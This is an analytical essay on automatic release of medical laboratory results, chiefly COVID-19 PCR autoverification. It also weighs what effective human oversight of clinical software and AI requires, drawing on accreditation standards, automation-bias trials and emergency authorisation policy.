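*Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), better known as AUTO15, is a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American standards body. Marquardt and colleagues expect the laboratory's own medical staff to establish, document and test the criteria for automatic release. They warn that the ready-made rule sets some companies sell can be dangerous because laboratories differ. They recommend starting with the filter that results are most likely to fail, and they insist on a rule that stops release after any flag for an instrument malfunction.

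The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, turns similar advice into conditions that its inspectors can check. Under CAP's *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016), a laboratory must test its autoverification before use, at least once a year afterwards, and after any change that could affect it. The computer must record which results it released and when. Staff must be able to suspend the software quickly, and the software must hold any result with a flag it doesn't recognise. *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021) presents a further condition, that laboratories keep a current written record of their rules.

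ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, normally requires authorised staff to review results before release. For automated release, ISO (2022) requires the laboratory to approve and validate the release criteria in advance, ensure that the staff responsible for releasing results understand those criteria, and suspend the process when necessary. The laboratory is also "ultimately responsible" for its information systems. *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), by Australia's accreditation body, NATA, classes the changes to the automated release clause since the 2012 edition as editorial, so laboratories had much the same duties when the pandemic began.

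A senior person signs the rules in each case. CAP looks for the laboratory director's approval, and Rimac and colleagues assign it to the laboratory manager. At Mayo, the specialist who tests the rules signs together with the medical director. This makes accountability for a wrong result fairly easy to trace, but it also changes what that person is accountable for, because a director who signs a rule approves thousands of future results without seeing them, while a scientist who reviews results approves each one for a particular patient.

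### The Hong Kong and Shanghai study

In *Diagnostic accuracy of autoverification and guidance system for COVID-19 RT-PCR results*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried autoverification software on 380,693 COVID-19 samples between 28 March and 10 April 2022. A laboratory in Hong Kong tested 266,035 of them, and a mobile laboratory at a Shanghai airport tested the other 114,658. The software and senior technologists read all the results in parallel.

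The software first checked the patient's details, instrument flags and quality controls. Each PCR test looked for two of the virus's genes and included an internal control, which shows whether the swab and the reaction worked. The software then sorted the samples by these rules:

- Positive: both genes produced a normal S-shaped curve, both Ct values were between 10 and 35, and they differed by no more than 3.
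- Negative: neither gene produced such a curve, and the instrument recorded no Ct for either.
- Indefinite: everything else, such as a misshapen curve, a Ct above 35, or an internal control outside its range of 15 to 36.

The system reported negatives at once, while staff retested the positive and indefinite samples. It also compared results with the person's other tests from the past week and warned of conflicts, such as a negative PCR result after a positive antigen test. The upper limit of 35 was partly a policy decision. Cai and colleagues say they chose the range because China had relaxed its controls somewhat as COVID-19 became less deadly.

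With the software, people had to read only 13.1% of samples in Hong Kong and 4.1% in Shanghai. Reading time fell from 53 hours to 26 minutes in Hong Kong and from 20 hours to 16 minutes in Shanghai. The saving is large, but smaller than these times suggest, because they cover only the software's work. At their average speed, technologists would need another seven hours to read the 34,969 Hong Kong samples the software left to people, and probably more because those samples were the difficult ones.

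In Hong Kong, the two sets of readings compare as follows:

| Software's reading | Technologists: positive | Technologists: negative | Technologists: indefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16,323 | 0 | 59 |
| Negative | 0 | 231,020 | 46 |
| Indefinite | 33 | 53 | 18,501 |

Cai and colleagues report a specificity of 99.87% for Hong Kong. Here, specificity means the share of samples the technologists wanted to retest that the software also held back, not the usual share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears. The technologists wanted to retest 34,962 samples, and the software held back all but 46 of them, as the table above shows.

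The technologists had classed all 46 samples as indefinite, and most indefinite samples in Hong Kong turned out to be positive. The technologists initially read 16,356 samples as positive, while the laboratory's final count was 32,198. Since nobody retested the negatives, at least 15,842 of the 18,606 indefinite samples (85%) must have ended up positive. If the 46 followed the same pattern, the software would have cleared about 39 infected people. The real number is probably lower, because the software detected no curve for either gene in these samples, so they may have held less virus than most indefinite ones. Even 39 would be about one in 800 of the positives that the laboratory found.

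Conversely, the software held back 53 samples that the technologists had read as negative. Some of these may have been infections that the technologists missed, but the paper does not explain the disagreement over either these samples or the 46. Rimac and colleagues advise laboratories to examine every sample that the software would release and a person would not, and the 46 should have been examined in this way.

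### Less than a second per sample

The technologists spent 53 hours on 266,035 samples, or about 0.7 seconds each. ISO 15189 expects a reviewer to weigh a result against the quality controls and, where appropriate, the patient's clinical information and earlier results, which nobody can do in that time.

The technologists probably read many samples at once, though. The laboratory processed the samples in 3,315 runs of up to 90, which gives about 58 seconds per run. Flat lines and rising curves are easy to tell apart when they appear together on a screen. Several technologists may also have worked at the same time. If so, and if the 53 hours is elapsed time, each had longer than 58 seconds per run. The paper does not say how many people did the reading.

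Even with a minute per run, a reviewer can do little more than spot unusual curves. Replacing this kind of review with software therefore removes less human judgement than it might seem to. Similarly, a laboratory's promise of human review during a surge means little unless the laboratory also states how many reviewers it has and how much time they have.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Cai and colleagues treated the technologists' reading as the correct answer. Their accuracy figures of 99.96% in Hong Kong and 100% in Shanghai therefore measure how often the software agreed with the technologists, not how often either identified infection correctly.

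In Shanghai, the technologists read 76 samples as positive and the software agreed on all 76, but the laboratory's final report listed only 12 positives. Retesting therefore failed to confirm at least 64 results on which people and software had agreed. Almost nobody at the airport was infected, so false positives could outnumber true ones even if the false-positive rate was very low.

The study could not detect missed infections in the same way, because staff did not retest samples that both readers called negative. If a bad swab or a weak reaction caused both to miss an infection, the result would count as a success. Retesting a random sample of the negatives would have helped show how common this was. The study was also not very independent, because several of its authors worked for Hybribio, the company whose laboratories ran the tests, or for a joint laboratory with it.

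### The last word on negatives

The software thus made the final decision on negatives, which were 87% of the Hong Kong samples and 96% of the Shanghai ones. There is a good case for this division of work, since negatives are numerous and mostly clear. In Hong Kong, the technologists had read none of the software's 231,066 negatives as positive. Leaving negatives to the software also gave staff more time for the doubtful samples.

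A false positive goes to a person and is tested again, which may correct it within hours, but a false negative gets no further check and the infected person is sent home. The software did not create this imbalance, since technologists also reported negatives without a retest. It did remove the brief look at the results in which somebody might have noticed that a whole run had strangely few positives or none.

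Human review matters most when the rule itself is wrong, as the thresholds were at the Immensa laboratory in England. Each wrong result can then look normal on its own. A laboratory can guard against this by tracking the share of positive results over time. ISO 15189 lists such trend analysis among the control methods that laboratories can use when they lack suitable control samples. A laboratory that lets software release negative results should probably track this share even if it has suitable control samples, and stop automatic release if the share drops without explanation.

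### A message the software did not know

The Hong Kong and Shanghai study does not show how well the software handles a faulty instrument, because none of its 4,862 runs produced an instrument error flag. The Mayo Clinic had trouble with a similar filter.

Mayo's central laboratory tests about 8,000 samples a day and delivers roughly one result per second. As Titus recounts, it installed new instruments and automation in stages while COVID-19 reduced on-site support. Some of the people who had built and maintained its autoverification rules left. Afterwards, a technologist noticed that the software had failed to hold a result from a haemolysed sample. The new instrument used a different message for haemolysis, which nobody had added to the rules, so the haemolysis filter had stopped working for three tests. Titus does not report which tests these were, how many wrong results went out, or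 whether any patient came to harm.

The technologist's alertness deserves credit, but the laboratory should not have had to depend on it. CAP's checklist already required software to hold any result with an unrecognised flag. Software that followed this rule would have held results carrying the new message. AUTO15 had warned that messages can differ even between two models from the same manufacturer.

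Testing could also have revealed the fault. In "dry" testing, staff feed simulated results into the software. This is cheap and covers many situations, but only those that staff thought to simulate. In "wet" testing, staff order a test for an imaginary patient and follow a real sample through the whole system. Block said that wet testing would have helped find the problem and that the laboratory had done too little of it. Mayo has since written a plan that specifies who tests each kind of change and how.

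This failure would be hard to blame on one person, because the manufacturer changed a message, the laboratory kept its old rules, and some of the staff who knew those rules had left. Accountability is clearer, since the laboratory had a duty to test its rules after changing instruments, and its medical director signs off on such tests. The same kind of failure is also a risk in a pandemic, when laboratories install new machines quickly and have few people to spare for testing them.

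### Software that learns to read results

Britain's large Lighthouse laboratories used FastFinder, a program from the Belgian company UgenTec that reads the shape of PCR curves. Cai and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2022 that all laboratories worldwide still relied on people to interpret COVID-19 PCR results. James Grayson, a UgenTec specialist quoted in Carter's *Harnessing the power of AI in the pandemic* (2021), said the program processed about 120,000 British samples a day at the peak. He argued that human error was likely because too few people were looking at too much data.

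It is less clear how much people still did. According to *Effect of Delta variant on viral burden and vaccine effectiveness*, FastFinder turned the raw data into results "with little manual intervention". *High throughput diagnostics and dynamic risk assessment of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*, another British study, describes human review alongside an AI algorithm that estimated each Ct and a fixed decision tree that classified the sample. Grayson said that unusual curves sometimes went to a clinician for final approval. These accounts may all be accurate for different laboratories, but "human review" could mean checking every sample or only the unusual ones. Reviewers may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what software suggests.

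Britain's Lighthouse laboratories also used a different rule from Hong Kong's, calling a sample positive if they found either of the two genes in the Hong Kong test, while Hong Kong required both. A sample with only one of these genes would have been positive in Glasgow and indefinite in Hong Kong, even if the software read the curves correctly.

UgenTec claimed in 2017, in CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence for automated, standardised interpretation of DNA testing results*, that FastFinder worked 30 times faster than people and removed human errors. The speed is plausible, but the claim about errors is harder to support because developers usually train and test such programs on human readings. *Automated post-run analysis of arrayed quantitative PCR amplification curves using machine learning* (Brintz, Operario and colleagues, 2025) used 165,214 curves that experts had already read. One model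 predicted whether a curve showed real amplification, and a second predicted the Ct. As in Hong Kong, the experts' reading was the gold standard, so such a comparison counts a model as wrong whenever it corrects an expert's mistake. *Harnessing of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis and Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections* describes a more modest use of AI, in which a deep-learning program called qPCRdeepNet looks for false positives among COVID-19 results.

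By 2026, researchers were also training software to decide which results to release. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* explains that they did so because fixed rules hold back many sound results, which people then have to review. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review from October 2026, describes a system that Zhu and colleagues developed with 6,382 biochemistry reports. The system passed 88.14% of reports in a double-blind trial. This rate shows how much work the system could save, but not how many of the passed reports were correct.

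Zhu and colleagues' best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It scored 0.985 on a scale where 1 means the model separates the two kinds of report perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Logistic regression, a simpler method that is easier to inspect, scored 0.742. A laboratory that chooses the random forest will find it harder to meet ISO 15189's requirement that the staff responsible for release understand the criteria. The combined vote of many trees on 38 measurements is much harder for a technologist to explain than a rule that holds a sample when its two Ct values differ by more than 3. Retraining the model also changes the criteria, so the laboratory would have to validate it again each time.

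The main guidance has changed little in the meantime. The catalogue entry for CLSI's *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2025) lists the 2019 edition as current. That edition leaves out microbiology and molecular medicine, so it does not clearly cover PCR tests for a virus, although Cai and colleagues based their system partly on it. CAP (2025) highlighted changes in digital pathology and patient-collected samples when it announced its latest checklists.

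AI agents that run laboratory equipment would make these rules even harder to apply. Coscientist, a system that chemists at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and write the code for a liquid-handling robot. It was used for research chemistry, where a failed run mostly wastes time and materials. ISO 15189 requires a medical laboratory to authorise, document and validate changes to its software before using them. An agent that writes new instructions for every run changes the software each time, so the laboratory would have to either validate each set of instructions or restrict the agent to procedures that a person has already approved.

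## What a human final say requires and when it helps

A final say is a person's power to approve, change or stop a machine's decision before it takes effect. The Hong Kong laboratory tried an arrangement in which people kept this power over doubtful COVID-19 samples but gave it up over negative ones. Whether patients lose anything depends on what a reviewer could have done with the power.

### Four kinds of oversight

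People can oversee a machine in four ways, which differ mainly in when the person acts:

- Approval before each act: nothing happens until a person agrees, as when licensed scientists at Santa Cruz reviewed every result before its release. Engineers say that such a person is "in the loop".
- Supervision with a stop button: the machine carries on unless somebody intervenes. This person is "on the loop", like a cleaner who can halt a disinfection robot.
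- Review afterwards: a person checks decisions that have already taken effect and tries to correct the wrong ones, for example by retesting some of last week's negative samples.
- Rules set in advance: a laboratory director approves a Ct cut-off, and the software applies it to everyone.

Only approval and supervision give someone the final say over an individual patient's case. A director who sets the rules has the final say only over a whole class of cases. Review afterwards is too late to prevent a badly cut bone, but it can correct a wrong test result in time if the laboratory reaches the patient before they have infected anyone.

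The right form of human final say also depends on how fast the machine acts. A stop button suits a swabbing arm that moves for a minute or more in front of an operator, but no one could press it in time to stop a test result that software sends to a doctor in less than a second. A laboratory that wants human control over individual results therefore has to hold each one until someone approves it.

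### What the person needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (the means to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives fatigue and drunkenness as examples of lost self-control and explains fitting intentions as the motivation to do the job properly.

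To have a real final say, a reviewer in a hospital or laboratory needs the authority to hold a result even when a manager wants the backlog cleared. They also need enough information, which for a PCR test means the curve and the patient's earlier results as well as the word "negative". They need to be able to interpret that information and to know how the machine tends to fail. Finally, they need time, and the Hong Kong technologists had little, averaging 0.7 seconds per sample.

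A person with the final say needs a workable alternative to accepting what the machine has done, and this requirement is the easiest to overlook. A technologist who distrusts a result can do little if the laboratory has no spare capacity to retest it. A nurse who distrusts a remotely operated ventilator needs a colleague in protective clothing who can go into the room.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these requirements law for "high-risk" systems, which, as adopted, include AI in many medical devices. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary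 competence, training, authority and support.

The Act sets no minimum reading time and no maximum number of cases per reviewer, so an organisation could comply with much of its wording and still give staff more cases than they can properly review. It also probably doesn't cover a table of fixed rules like the one at Santa Cruz, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Such software can release just as many wrong results.

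### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of what control over a machine requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control, but nobody had worked out what it meant. It requires more than a person being present, since someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

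The account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two tests into conditions called tracking and tracing.

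Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in other situations as well as the present one. For example, COVID-19 test software should report an infection if the person is infected, but not if the same person is healthy. The system needn't be perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

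A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well until someone tested it on a husky in the snow. The Mayo Clinic's filter for burst blood cells had a similar weakness. It tracked one instrument's message instead of the damage itself, and measuring its accuracy on ordinary samples would not have revealed the problem.

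Tracing means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person in the system's design or use who was in a position to understand what the system could do. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. A pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do. If the check misses a fault because an engineer did poor work, responsibility traces back to the engineer. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should check before a shift whether the screen shows enough to recognise a bad run, and the software's maker should make that check possible.

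On this account, a machine can make many decisions and still be under meaningful human control, because it may track the reasons of a designer or legislator instead of its operator's. The Hong Kong software's upper Ct limit of 35, for example, partly reflected China's relaxed COVID-19 policy, whether or not the technologist on duty agreed with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons matter, and that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad goals. Their conditions help identify where control has failed, but a laboratory can't use them to decide how many results a person should read.

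### People notice what the machine was not built for

The case for giving a person the final say depends on the premises that people notice problems the machine was not built to handle, that patients are owed a decision by someone who can answer to them, and that naming the person who decides keeps it clear who is accountable.

The Mayo technologist who noticed that the blood-cell filter had failed is a good example of the first premise. But automation bias often leads reviewers to accept a machine's mistakes.

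*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly. The AI was fictitious and erred far more often than real systems do, so these figures do not estimate how often radiologists are misled at work.

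A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Laboratory staff could similarly come to treat unflagged results as safe. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

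Doctors make similar mistakes with language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial first posted in 2025, tested 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training on six fictional cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, which was sound for one group but contained serious errors in three cases for the other. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. Training evidently did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training helped.

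*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Some physicians also saw a general warning cue showing the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

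This suggests that a reviewer does better when something flags the doubtful cases. But the warnings came from other models, which may be wrong in the same cases as the first model. The trial also does not show how physicians would respond to warnings if only one piece of advice in a thousand were wrong.

People and machines can also make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestion and 38.8% where they couldn't. The difference between those two match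 rates could be due to chance, and the paper lists the tool's maker among its authors' affiliations. Still, the 38.8% suggests that many of the assistant's errors came in cases that also misled doctors working alone, and a human reviewer is least useful in such cases.

Some machine failures are visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and had no good way to notice the overall pattern. Someone has to review the combined results, which is a separate job from approving individual cases.

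### Tired reviewers and fading skills

A pandemic makes the reviewer's job harder because fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads reduce attention. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists time pressure and a highly accurate system among the main causes of automation bias. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, because the reviewer has stopped expecting them.

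Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review worthwhile. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI. Sánchez calls this an early signal, since the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall.

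Yang and colleagues expected a similar decline in surgeons' dexterity and basic skills as robots took over more of the physical work. This matters for any robot whose safety plan relies on a surgeon taking over when it fails. A hospital can keep some cases for people to do alone, which preserves their skill and lets the hospital measure it. It may have to suspend this practice during a surge, and if the Polish result is right, a few months without it may be enough to weaken their skills.

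### Someone who can answer to the patient

When a positive test forces someone to isolate or leads a hospital to cancel their operation, they can reasonably ask why. They may have information that the software lacks, such as a recent infection that could explain a weak positive. A human should be able to listen to them, explain the decision and reopen it. This matters for respect as well as accuracy, so it would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people.

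Patients also benefit from quick, correct answers, and requiring human approval can make answers slower and less accurate. While a positive result awaits approval, the infected person may keep meeting others. Some machines also now do better than the people who check them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians had a median score on difficult written cases of 76% with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

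How people and machines work together can narrow this gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the physician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Of 70 American physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and scored 85%. The other 43 answered first and scored 75%, then saw the AI's analysis and raised their score to 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it. Some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

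The AI's second opinion was also not very independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI anchored on the physician's answer. A hospital that wants a machine and a person to check each other should therefore have each produce an answer before seeing the other's.

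For some tasks, no specialist reviews the machine's result. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, software detected eye damage in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. Someone still needs to explain the result to the patient and arrange treatment, but that person doesn't have to approve the result first.

The patient's claim to an answer thus supports a right to reach a responsible person more strongly than a requirement that someone approve every result. A laboratory could release a negative result automatically and give the patient the phone number of a scientist who can order another test. When an act can't be undone, as in surgery, an explanation afterwards is a poor substitute for a person's judgement beforehand, and the patient has a much stronger claim to that judgement.

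### Whether a named decider keeps accountability clear

If a scientist signs every result, everyone knows whom to ask when one is wrong. But the signature may hide how little the scientist could have done to prevent the error. The scientist can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from a machine's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence is against this. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms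 seem safe to adopt and let agencies and suppliers blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

Green would shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification through a democratic process.

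One reply is that a laboratory can check its reviewers more easily than many government agencies can. A court may never learn whether it was right to detain someone, because nobody sees what the person would have done if released. A laboratory can retest a sample, and it can also plant samples with known results among the routine ones and count how many errors its reviewers catch.

Defenders of oversight can also point to the trials by Qazi and Everett and their colleagues, in which a better design improved people's performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which cites Green's article, offers a framework for making oversight effective. These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but Green's demand for evidence still stands. If oversight works only under certain conditions, a hospital that relies on it should show that its reviewers work under those conditions.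 A sudden outbreak may leave no time for a public process, but a laboratory could still plant test samples within days.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers sometimes change a correct result to a wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from October 2026, therefore recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that hospitals can count how often human review introduced an error as well as how often it corrected one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors often recognised how suspicious an image was, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed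 the treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate.

When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer can do more harm than good. Suppose software reads 100,000 results and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors they see but wrongly changes 0.1% of the correct results. The laboratory can have this person read everything, or only the 13,000 results that the software has flagged as doubtful, which contain 80 of the 100 errors.

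| Who reads what | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer reads all 100,000 results | 50 | about 100 | about 150 |
| Reviewer reads the 13,000 flagged results | 40 | about 13 | about 73 |

Reviewing every result leaves more errors than reviewing none, because there are 99,900 correct results to spoil and only 100 wrong ones to fix. Suppose a share p of the results is wrong, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the correct results. Review then reduces the number of errors only if c × p is greater than s × (1 − p). With the numbers above, this means more than about one result in 500 must be wrong. The flagged results exceed that threshold, with about one in 160 wrong, but the full set has only one error in 1,000 results. The 87,000 unflagged results have one in 4,350, so a reviewer who read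 those would remove 10 errors and add 87.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. If automation bias reduced the catch rate to 10% and the reviewer spoiled as many results as before, reading the flagged results would remove 8 errors and add 13. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. Reading all 100,000 results would still be worthwhile if each error removed was more than twice as harmful as each error added, which might well be true of a missed infection on a cancer ward.

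The laboratory can also limit what reviewers may do. If they can hold a result for retesting but cannot reverse it, a reviewer who doubts a correct result uses up a test and a few hours instead of producing a wrong result. This makes wider review much safer, provided the laboratory has enough capacity for the retests.

Releasing unflagged results without review is safe only while the software works as expected. Retesting a random 1,000 of them would normally find no errors. If a faulty rule made 2% of them wrong, the same check would find about 20, more than enough to reveal the problem. People are therefore most useful when they set and test the rules, read the doubtful results and check a small sample of the rest, with the authority to stop automatic release if the sample looks bad.

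### Mammograms read once or twice

A large Swedish trial shows how this can work with real patients. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them find suspicious areas.

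The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This 12% reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. The radiologists' reading workload fell by about 44%, according to Sánchez.

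The hospitals thus cut the reading work by almost half without missing more cancers. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from marking suspicious areas. It tested one AI system in one country's screening programme and did not measure deaths or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

The study by Gommers and colleagues also had at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms, so it does not show that software could safely clear the low-risk ones alone, as the Hong Kong software did with negative samples. But the researchers could find errors that both the software and the radiologists had missed, because they waited to see who developed cancer. A COVID-19 laboratory could do something similar much faster by counting how many of the people it had cleared tested positive within the next few days.

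## Whether a pandemic justifies giving robots more authority

Human review helps only if there are enough reviewers, and in a pandemic there often aren't. Some people therefore argue that a machine may decide things in an emergency that it may not decide in ordinary times. The argument has three premises:

- Doctors, nurses and technicians are scarce, and their work exposes them to infection.
- Patients and samples arrive faster than people can examine them.
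- Delay costs lives, because sick people get worse and infected people who are waiting for a result infect others.

The strongest version of the argument for giving robots more authority compares them with what patients would otherwise get. The alternative to an automatic test result is normally one that a scientist has read, but in a surge that result may arrive too late to matter. A machine that makes more mistakes than a scientist can then still be the better choice.

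Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 samples a day and its scientists can review 8,000. After ten days, 20,000 samples are waiting, and a new sample waits two and a half days for review. After twenty days, the wait is five days. Many infected people will have passed the virus on before their samples are reviewed, however careful the review is.

In the same example, the laboratory is short of 2,000 reviews a day, so letting software release 2,000 clear negatives a day would stop the queue from growing. A shortage of reviewers justifies giving software only enough authority to cover the shortage, since scientists can still read the other 8,000 samples.

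### Distance is not autonomy

The risk of infection is a reason to keep staff away from patients, and staff can keep their distance by controlling a robot remotely, without letting it make decisions. In a survey by Murphy and colleagues, people controlled just over half of the robots, often because the job needed their expertise or company.

Remote control saves some labour, but less than autonomy, because somebody still has to steer the robot. Magid, Zakiev and colleagues (2021), in *Automating pandemic mitigation*, point out that a doctor who visits by robot can see several patients in a short time. But Di Lallo and colleagues report that physicians found it hard to learn to operate an ultrasound robot, mainly because of hand-eye coordination, and that most medical devices need modification before a robot can use them.

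A robot can also take over some of the steering while a person still makes the decisions. Di Lallo and colleagues describe a disinfection robot from the University of Southern California with ultraviolet lamps on its arm. An operator tells it what to disinfect and it plans its own path, which makes the operator's job easier.

### Where the samples were waiting

Early in the pandemic, American laboratories had such a backlog that test results took many days, according to the FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025). Human review did not necessarily cause the backlog, because laboratories also ran short of chemicals, instruments and people to prepare samples.

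Magid and colleagues describe robotic laboratories that save much time preparing samples, although they "do not produce final results". The laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in three weeks by running a partly manual line alongside an automated one, since full automation would have taken longer. In both cases, the machines saved time mostly by moving liquids.

A laboratory should find out what is delaying its results before it lets software release them without human review. If samples are waiting for a free PCR instrument, automatic release will not speed up the results. The case for it is much stronger if finished results are waiting for someone to review them.

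### How emergency authorisation worked

The argument also depends on how often the machine is wrong, and an emergency leaves less time to find out. US law allows the FDA to authorise medical products in an emergency before they have passed its ordinary review, but only after the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that the circumstances justify it. According to the FDA's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices*, the Secretary made these declarations for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020, for respirators on 2 March and for other devices on 24 March.

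The FDA could then issue an emergency use authorisation (EUA) for a product if, among other criteria, no adequate, approved and available alternative existed. The law requires only a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective", a lower standard than ordinary review requires. A separate law shielded makers from many lawsuits.

*FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examines how the FDA used this power between January and May 2020. The FDA kept changing its approach to get more tests into use, and it accepted less evidence because developers struggled to obtain samples from patients. The Office concluded that such decisions often risked lowering test quality and that some problematic tests reached the market.

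The FDA also allowed some tests into use before reviewing them. It later authorised some of these, rejected others because of poor performance or data, and never reviewed the rest, according to *COVID-19* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. According to the inspector general's report, quoted by MedTech Dive, "weeks or months" may have passed before the FDA reviewed a test and required its developer to fix it. Most of the 237 developers who answered the inspector general's survey had never taken a product through FDA review.

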